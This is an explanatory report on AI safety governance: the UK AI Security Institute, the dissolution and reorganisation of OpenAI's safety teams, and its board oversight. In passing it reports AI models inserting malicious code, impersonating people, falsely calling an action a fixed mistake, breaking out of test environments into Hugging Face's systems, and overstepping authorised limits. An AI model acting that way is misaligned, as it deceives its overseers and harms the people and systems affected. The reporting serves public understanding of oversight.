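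In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on models it had tested with live internet access. GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* describes how models including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to insert malicious code into real software and posed as real people to deceive others. When asked to explain itself, one model falsely said its action was a mistake that it had already fixed. The institute has also compared Chinese models with their leading rivals, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

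These reports are good evidence that the institute can still criticise a company by name. Anthropic had signed its agreement with the government on the day of the renaming, but the August report still included Mythos 5. Some research on social effects also survived, including a large study of how chatbots change people's opinions, published in *Science*.

However, outsiders can judge only what the institute chooses to publish. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. If a company had persuaded the institute to delay or omit a finding, the public would probably not know.

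The institute's directors also warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter on 29 November 2026 that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and used it to argue for an international agreement on AI. Because he welcomed the warning, the letter is weak evidence that the directors could publish something a prime minister wanted to suppress.

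### Money, staff and leadership

The institute had 23 technical staff in its early months. In September 2026 it had more than 100, according to Mint. Many took a pay cut to join from AI companies, universities or safety organisations. The same article reports that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025 and that its annual budget is about £66 million, so the £240 million presumably covers several years.

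The institute's directors have changed more often than its chair. Hogarth was chair at the renaming and still was in July 2026. An early 2026 copy of the Wikipedia article *AI Security Institute* names Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, as interim director. By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the letter to Burnham.

Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, splitting her time between Downing Street and the institute (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). In September 2026 she became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Holding both roles may help her get the institute's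 findings to the prime minister quickly, but it may also make it harder for her to criticise a policy on which she has advised.

None of these leaders appears to have been hostile to the institute's work. Three prime ministers from two parties have kept it, and the government has given it more money since the name changed. The British case shows that a government can drop "safety" from a title and bias from a remit while the testing and critical reports continue, but not how the institute would fare under a minister who wanted the reports stopped. The renaming itself didn't stop the work in the US either. The centre there went on testing, and it halted publication a year later because of a separate instruction.

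### A government office without a statute

The institute is an office within a government department and has no separate legal existence. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until Burnham's reorganisation of July 2026 moved it to the Cabinet Office. In October its website still described it as a directorate of the old department, which suggests how quickly a prime minister can move such a body.

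*Machinery of Government changes* places the institute in the same department as AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the civil service. The new AI Taskforce, which has little in common with the 2023 taskforce beyond its name, is meant to drive strategy and use AI to benefit growth and public services. The institute's new parent department, like its old one, has an interest in promoting AI, though it is closer to the prime minister. No law prevents ministers from telling the institute to spend less time on testing and more on helping departments buy AI.

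The institute gains access to models by agreement with the companies that make them, and a company can refuse. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended this arrangement. He called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique" and said only the United States shared it, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

Anthropic did so the following month, releasing Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, describes this as the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about it in Parliament. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute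 was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

Anthropic's refusal came weeks after the institute's critical report on Mythos 5 and may have been retaliation, though no evidence confirms this. Anthropic had given no reason when ITPro published its article. OpenAI still submitted its next model, even though its GPT-5.6 Sol appeared in the same report. British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

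Later news made that explanation more plausible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes a reported White House request that companies keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. If the report is accurate, a foreign government can weaken the institute without influencing anyone who works there. A British law could give the institute the right to test models sold in Britain, but an American company under pressure from Washington might respond by delaying its British release.

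### The debate over a statute in 2026

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill on 14 September 2026. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee wanted a single independent statutory body to oversee AI companies, write codes of practice and impose sanctions. The committee pointed out that no British regulator could test a model before release or block one that posed an unacceptable risk. *AI Regulation Under Pressure*, a law-firm commentary published by Mondaq, reports that the committee also wanted the AI Security Institute to have a stronger role and a statutory basis.

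The Commons business committee made a different proposal in November. It wanted a regulator with the power to pause dangerous training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The institute would remain a separate source of technical advice. LabourList had earlier published a third option, making the institute itself the regulator.

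| Proposal | Who would enforce the rules | Role of the institute |
|---|---|---|
| LabourList article, December 2025 | The institute | Monitoring AI development and enforcing a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | A new independent body with a statutory basis | A stronger role with its own statutory basis |
| Commons business committee, November 2026 | A new regulator with a statutory basis | Technical evidence for ministers, who would decide what risks to accept |

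Making the institute the regulator would give legal powers to people who already know how to test models, but companies might share less with its scientists if anything they disclosed could lead to a penalty. A separate regulator would let the institute keep its relationship with companies, but the regulator would have to hire its own specialists from a small pool or depend on the institute's findings. A legal right of access to models would matter more than which body held it, because it would stop companies from choosing which models the state could test.

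According to Mondaq, OpenAI has also asked for AI-specific rules in Britain that give the institute a central role. It may have done so because it respects the institute's expertise, or because it prefers a familiar tester to an unknown regulator.

The government has been reluctant to commit itself. In October 2025 a peer asked whether it would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing if it became the right way to protect the public.

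*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Narayan was unwilling to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop an advanced language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who trains a model on their material without a licence, but this is not a ban on developing models. Copyright law also gives the institute no right to examine a model that a company has trained abroad.

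Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the Joint Committee, introduced his own bill to prohibit superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave the bill little chance because it lacked government support. The deadline for ministers to respond to his committee's report has since passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

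## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set up four teams in 2023 and 2024 to prepare for AI much more powerful than its products at the time. It had closed three by February 2026, and that August it denied having closed the fourth. The teams had even less protection than the British and American testing bodies, because they existed only by company policy and worked for the managers whose plans they were supposed to question. Regulatory capture is the wrong term for what happened to them, because a company already controls its own staff. But a company can still take away its staff's work, and the four teams lost theirs in different ways.

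### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who ran the company's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. They had four years to find a way to control AI smarter than humans. They planned to build an automated researcher about as good at alignment as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to apply it to the harder problems.

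OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over the four years. The promise did not say how much the team would get each year, so OpenAI could have kept it by providing little at first and a large amount in the final year. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that company leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for processors. OpenAI had made the promise in a public announcement, not a contract, so the team could not enforce it.

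Sutskever and Leike resigned that same month, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike said publicly that he left because he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time and his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. He also accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "building shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

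The remaining members joined other research groups, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, took charge of alignment. Leike went to Anthropic to continue similar research, and Schulman followed him there in August. The field therefore kept much of the team's expertise. Within three months, OpenAI lost its two alignment leaders and the only safety team to which it had publicly promised a fixed share of its computing power.

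### AGI Readiness

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on whether the company and the rest of the world could cope with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The team was small, and OpenAI made no public promise about what resources it would get.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left after six years at the company. His reasons were milder than Jan Leike's. He wanted to publish with fewer restrictions, work on problems that affect the whole industry, and comment on AI policy independently. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

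The team's economists moved to a group under OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other members joined various teams, and Brundage arranged for the new Mission Alignment team to take over some of their projects. He later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The closure probably did less damage than the loss of a testing team would have, because an adviser can do much of the job from outside, perhaps with more credibility, while someone who tests unreleased models needs the company's permission to see them.

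### Mission Alignment

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher. Its job was to keep the company true to its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and to explain that mission to employees and the public. The team had six or seven members and did not test models.

In February 2026 the newsletter *Platformer* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. A spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation and said the members were doing similar work elsewhere in the company. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, a role in which he was to study how AI would change the world. By August he had left OpenAI, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

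Some of AGI Readiness's projects had thus been reassigned twice in sixteen months, and the person who took them over the first time had left. Each time, OpenAI could truthfully say that someone had taken over the work. Outsiders cannot tell how much of it continues, because OpenAI never published a list of the projects.

### Preparedness

OpenAI's safety rules depend on work done by its Preparedness team. In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI said this new team would lead research and monitoring on catastrophic risks. That December, OpenAI (2023) gave the team a role in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the rules for measuring how dangerous a model is and deciding which safeguards it needs. According to OpenAI (2025), the team identified, forecast and quantified dangerous capabilities, while other teams studied alignment or policed how customers used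 the products.

Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold in a dangerous capability until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs such safeguards during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides responsibility for these decisions among three groups. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. Management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The Preparedness team has no vote, and it influenced decisions by producing the evidence for them.

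The leadership of OpenAI's Preparedness team changed often. Its first head, MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry, was moved to other research in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had also left the role by 2025. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus shares, so it was at least willing to pay for the work. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

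### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in July 2026. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. This was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

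In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and many other articles repeated the story. OpenAI then told several outlets that it had not disbanded the team. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article on 18 August.

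| Claim | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Separate senior people are responsible for biological and for cyber risks | Both sides agree |
| These people report to Saachi Jain | OpenAI's statement, which nobody has contradicted |
| Dylan Scandinaro stopped running Preparedness and now studies AI systems that improve themselves | Reported, and not part of OpenAI's denial |
| The change cost no jobs | Reported as apparently true |
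| OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team | The *Financial Times* reported it and OpenAI denies it |

Both accounts could be accurate if they use "team" differently. The *Financial Times* may have meant a single group with its own head, and OpenAI may have meant everyone who does preparedness work, whichever group they belong to. According to CTech, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". That description fits better if the single group no longer exists. OpenAI could mostly settle the question by naming the team's current head and members and saying whether they still write a joint assessment of each model.

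The three subjects OpenAI listed match the three kinds of capability its framework tracks, so each has someone in charge. The thresholds and the approval procedure did not change. It is unclear who is responsible for risks that combine subjects. A model might be only moderately good at biology and at hacking, but good enough at both to help someone steal a laboratory's data and then use it. Jain may now be the only person whose job covers that combination, and she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

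Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had promised to "evolve" the framework itself to cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on legal duties in California and Europe, still treats the older framework as the foundation. In late September the company was working on another framework, for "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

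No revised Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. It adds that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves unclear whether every decision goes to the group. A revised framework should settle this, since the group is now the most obvious place where anyone looks at all the risks together.

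### One central team or many safety specialists

People who prefer to spread safety staff through product and research teams point out that a central team, which assesses systems other people built, often learns about problems late. The Next Web describes the danger that colleagues will file warnings with such a team instead of acting on them. A biologist who works beside the engineers training a model can notice a worrying ability in the first week and suggest a change to the training data, while a central assessor may first see the finished model a month before release, when every change is hard to make.

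The main argument for a central team is that it faces less pressure to launch. Suppose the same biologist finds the problem two days before a launch. If her manager is responsible for the launch, she has to request a delay from the person with the most to lose from it. A central team has its own manager, who gets no credit for shipping the product. The team can also apply one standard to every model, and directors, journalists and regulators know whom to ask afterwards.

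A central safety team is easier to abolish than specialists scattered across the company, because management can do it with one memo, as happened with Superalignment. But the abolition makes the news. Management can reduce the number of scattered specialists gradually, by leaving posts vacant or giving people other work, and outsiders may never notice.

The two designs can be combined. Specialists can do the testing inside the research teams, while a small central group receives their results directly, writes the overall assessment and reports to someone who does not run product launches. OpenAI has parts of this design, with specialists by subject, a head of safety above them and an advisory group drawn from the whole company. But the head of safety reports to a vice president who also runs research, and management can reject the advisory group's recommendations.

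OpenAI's experience before the reorganisation is a reason not to expect too much from a central safety team. The Hugging Face break-in happened while Preparedness still had its own head. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had until then monitored the model uses it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Preparedness had asked for wider monitoring.

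California blames OpenAI's management. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the state is right, moving the safety staff would have made little difference either way, because the people who ignored the rules ranked above them.

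### What happened with Astra

On 6 August 2026, about a week after it reportedly broke up the Preparedness team, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

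The company announced its conclusion the next day and paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required the slowdown. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that for two weeks it had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had decided by 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

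This is good evidence that the reorganised staff could apply an existing rule quickly, even when it was expensive. It is weaker evidence that spreading out the staff works in the long run. The central team had spent more than two years developing the evaluations, and the people who knew how to run them were still at the company. The company was also under unusual public scrutiny after the break-in, so a quick release would have been hard to defend. OpenAI has not said who made the decision. It could have been the new subject leads, the advisory group or Sam Altman, the chief executive.

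The second decision, several weeks later, concerned a different kind of risk. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), a Reuters story from late September, says the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. In its November post, OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

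OpenAI caught a model overstepping its authority, a problem outside both biology and cybersecurity that a company with only subject specialists might have missed. That counts against the fear that nobody would be responsible for risks that cross subjects, although the alignment researchers, who were never part of Preparedness, may have found the problem.

In both cases management chose the delay, at least in the end, so neither shows what happens when safety staff want to stop a release and management wants to go ahead. If OpenAI were to overrule its safety staff, outsiders might learn of it only from an employee.

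One of OpenAI's new safeguards makes it less necessary for anyone to win such an argument. Automated monitors alert the safety, security and research teams when they detect that a model may have crossed a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The three teams share responsibility, but because the default is to stop, a junior employee on call doesn't have to persuade anyone. OpenAI could write a similar default into its release decisions, so that a model stayed unreleased unless the safety staff approved it.

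### Stay, object or leave

When management breaks up a safety team or changes its leader, each member has to decide whether to leave or to stay and try to change things. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a company, party or state gets worse. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, makes people put off leaving and try voice first.

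An employee's complaint carries more weight if she could leave, but once she has left she can no longer argue from inside the company. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that they would also have complained most effectively. Managers who dislike criticism may be glad to see them go.

Hirschman also considered organisations whose failures harm everyone, including people who have left. Someone who believes an AI company might cause a catastrophe is no safer after resigning. The worse things get, the stronger the reason to stay and prevent something worse, and a person can keep reasoning this way long after losing all influence. He gave the example of officials in the Johnson administration who opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to expect their objections, listened politely and discounted them.

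Staff who stay keep their skills and institutional memory in the company. Those who remained at OpenAI probably helped speed the August decision on Astra. The drawback is that management can point to them as proof that nothing has changed, as OpenAI did when it named its research leaders in reply to the *Financial Times*. Scandinaro also stayed, but to work on a narrower subject, so his presence alone does not preserve the job he used to do.

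Employees who object while a decision is still open can improve it, but they may put their jobs at risk. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that they had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to understand. OpenAI's new monitoring relies partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, so a design that hid this reasoning would weaken that monitoring.

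OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns". It had suspected them of passing details of its designs to an outside researcher. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving public details. The three deny the leak and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. A company may have good reason to protect its designs, and nobody outside OpenAI has seen the evidence. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* recalls a precedent from April 2024, when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on Superalignment, over an alleged leak, which he disputed.

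Whatever the truth about the leak, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Wang worried that they would be too afraid to tell outside auditors what was going on. This concern matters more since November, when OpenAI agreed to give four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that their access includes discussions with OpenAI's researchers and engineers. The fired researchers had campaigned for more such outside scrutiny, but OpenAI linked the agreements to its promises under the White House accord, so the campaign may have had little influence on them.

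The public learns something from a resignation only if the employee explains it. Until May 2024, OpenAI discouraged this by asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and published his reasons in *The Atlantic*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing models and fixing problems afterwards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. His three and a half years at the company gave readers reason to take this seriously. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

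A leader's resignation can also end the safety work it was meant to defend. All four teams closed or changed at about the time their leader left or took another job, which suggests that each team's position depended heavily on one person. A leader considering resignation can reduce the damage by first training a deputy and putting test methods and past results in the company's records for a successor. Before he left, Brundage arranged where some of his projects would go, but this protected them only until the next reorganisation.

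## Oversight boards at OpenAI and Anthropic

The oversight boards at OpenAI and Anthropic sit above management, unlike OpenAI's safety teams. OpenAI is overseen by the board of a nonprofit, which has its own safety committee. Anthropic has a group of trustees who choose company directors. Both bodies hold some of the strongest safety powers in their companies. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive. Most of its members lost their seats within five days.

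### The November 2023 board crisis

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, and OpenAI warned them that its mission came before their profits. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. The directors could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote without asking anyone else.

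On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chair. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples.

Altman's dismissal was legally valid, but the directors could not make employees stay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned.

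Many employees were loyal to Altman and also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a mass departure would probably have ended the deal. Investors who could not vote against the directors could still withhold money, and several pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft supplied the computing power for OpenAI's models and had rights to use its technology, so if OpenAI had collapsed, Microsoft could have continued much of the work with the same people.

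The directors weakened their position by explaining so little. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Some employees might have found this persuasive in November 2023, but the dispute was over by the time she said it.

Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. The agreement rebuilt the board by changing its members and left its legal powers the same. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024 after a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to his dismissal,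 and that the old board had acted within its authority.

A board whose only power is to dismiss the chief executive will rarely use it, because dismissal threatens the whole company. Delaying the release of one model does much less damage and gives employees little reason to resign. OpenAI's next oversight body did not have the power to delay releases at first, but received it later.

### The Safety and Security Committee

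OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month the company dissolved its Superalignment team. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five senior employees also joined, including the heads of preparedness, security and alignment. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards before making recommendations to the full board.

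Altman's membership was a weakness because the committee would be judging decisions he had made. The employees on the committee had a similar conflict, since they were assessing their own departments. Fortune (2024) noted that Altman's role could attract scrutiny after Jan Leike's public criticism of OpenAI's safety culture.

In September 2024 OpenAI turned the group into an independent committee of the board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. Altman was no longer a member. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI promised that its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases. The committee could delay a release until it was satisfied, but OpenAI said it held this authority "along with the full board", so it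 was unclear whether the committee could act if the other directors disagreed.

### The terms agreed with two attorneys general

OpenAI completed a larger restructuring in October 2025. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces this effort to Altman's removal and return. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, which can earn profits for stockholders but also has a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept control through special shares called Class N stock.

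OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters and charitable assets. Both officials supervise charities. Fortune (2025) reports that Delaware issued a "statement of no objection" and California agreed not to oppose the plan in court, after each obtained concessions. California's terms are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed.

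The memorandum gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. On questions of safety or security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. A director therefore could not lawfully treat the revenue lost to a delay as a reason to release an unsafe model.

The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.

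The committee's power to stop training is less certain. The memorandum puts "model development" under its oversight, which supports a broad reading, but the most drastic measure it lists is halting a release. The answer may depend on the contract, which OpenAI hasn't published. This matters because OpenAI's agents have broken out of their test environments before being released. If the committee learned of such a breakout during a training run, it could clearly block the release of the finished model, but it might not be able to end the run.

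The committee belongs to the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's board chooses its members. That board also chooses its own new directors. The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's, but can attend the company's board meetings and receive its board papers.

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit can change the safety committee's powers if it first notifies California's attorney general of any material change. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto or set a minimum notice period. Abolishing the committee's power to halt releases would be harder, because OpenAI promised in a memorandum with the attorney general that the committee would keep it, and neither party can end the memorandum alone. California could ask a San Francisco court to enforce that promise.

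The attorney general gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control or a reduction in the rights of Class N shares. That is enough time to prepare a lawsuit, and the state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But the nonprofit can give up its Class N shares, and it would lose several of its rights if it did. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

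### How independent the nonprofit is

The nonprofit can independently approve or reject changes the company requests only if its directors are willing to disagree with the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of the restructuring, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board in September 2026.

The agreements partly address this by requiring, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two new directors, David Vélez, chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, but each sits on both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. The critics pointed out that both men's companies are OpenAI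 customers, which gives them another reason to want its products released on time.

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September. While at OpenAI, he helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. He left in 2021 and founded an alignment research centre. He was also one of Anthropic's first trustees and later worked at the US testing centre. If he stays off the company's board, his appointment meets the requirement for a second separate director.

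Christiano is better placed than most directors to question OpenAI's technical claims. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He did not think that OpenAI or the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. But he is one member of a committee, and the board that appointed him can choose different members later.

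The committee also seems to have little staff support. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to support its oversight of the company, although it had hired people to give out grants. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". If the other directors share his view, the committee is unlikely to get many staff.

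Without engineers of their own, the committee's four or five part-time directors have to rely on briefings from the managers they oversee. The nonprofit could correct this without a new law or agreement. Under California's terms, the company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement about what is needed. The nonprofit could ask for a few engineers to work only for the committee, with direct access to test results.

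Commentators disagree about how effective the structure is. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told LAist that the agreement set out a "pretty active role" for the committee, even though the nonprofit owned only a minority of the company. They could both be right, since Weissman was describing the nonprofit's past behaviour and Bartlett its new legal powers.

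### The committee's part in the 2026 pauses

Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, is the best evidence that the committee has used its powers. He said that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions. He reported no resistance from the company. OpenAI has not said which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

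Those delays came before the better-known pauses over Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra in August and September 2026. The committee's part in the later decisions is mostly undocumented. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the GPT-6.1 decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. It quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and does not mention the committee.

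The committee may still have been involved. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch, describes it as having the final say over releases such as Astra. Managers who expect a refusal may also withdraw a model before the committee has to vote. But outsiders can't tell whether the committee influenced management's decision in this way or only approved it.

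The record is only slightly better for the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in July that the committee was overseeing its investigation. The company has not disclosed whether the committee knew before the break-in that models had escaped earlier test environments. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After an internal server crashed, the company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. If nobody told the committee about these warnings, its power to intervene was of little use.

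### What Musk's lawsuit settled

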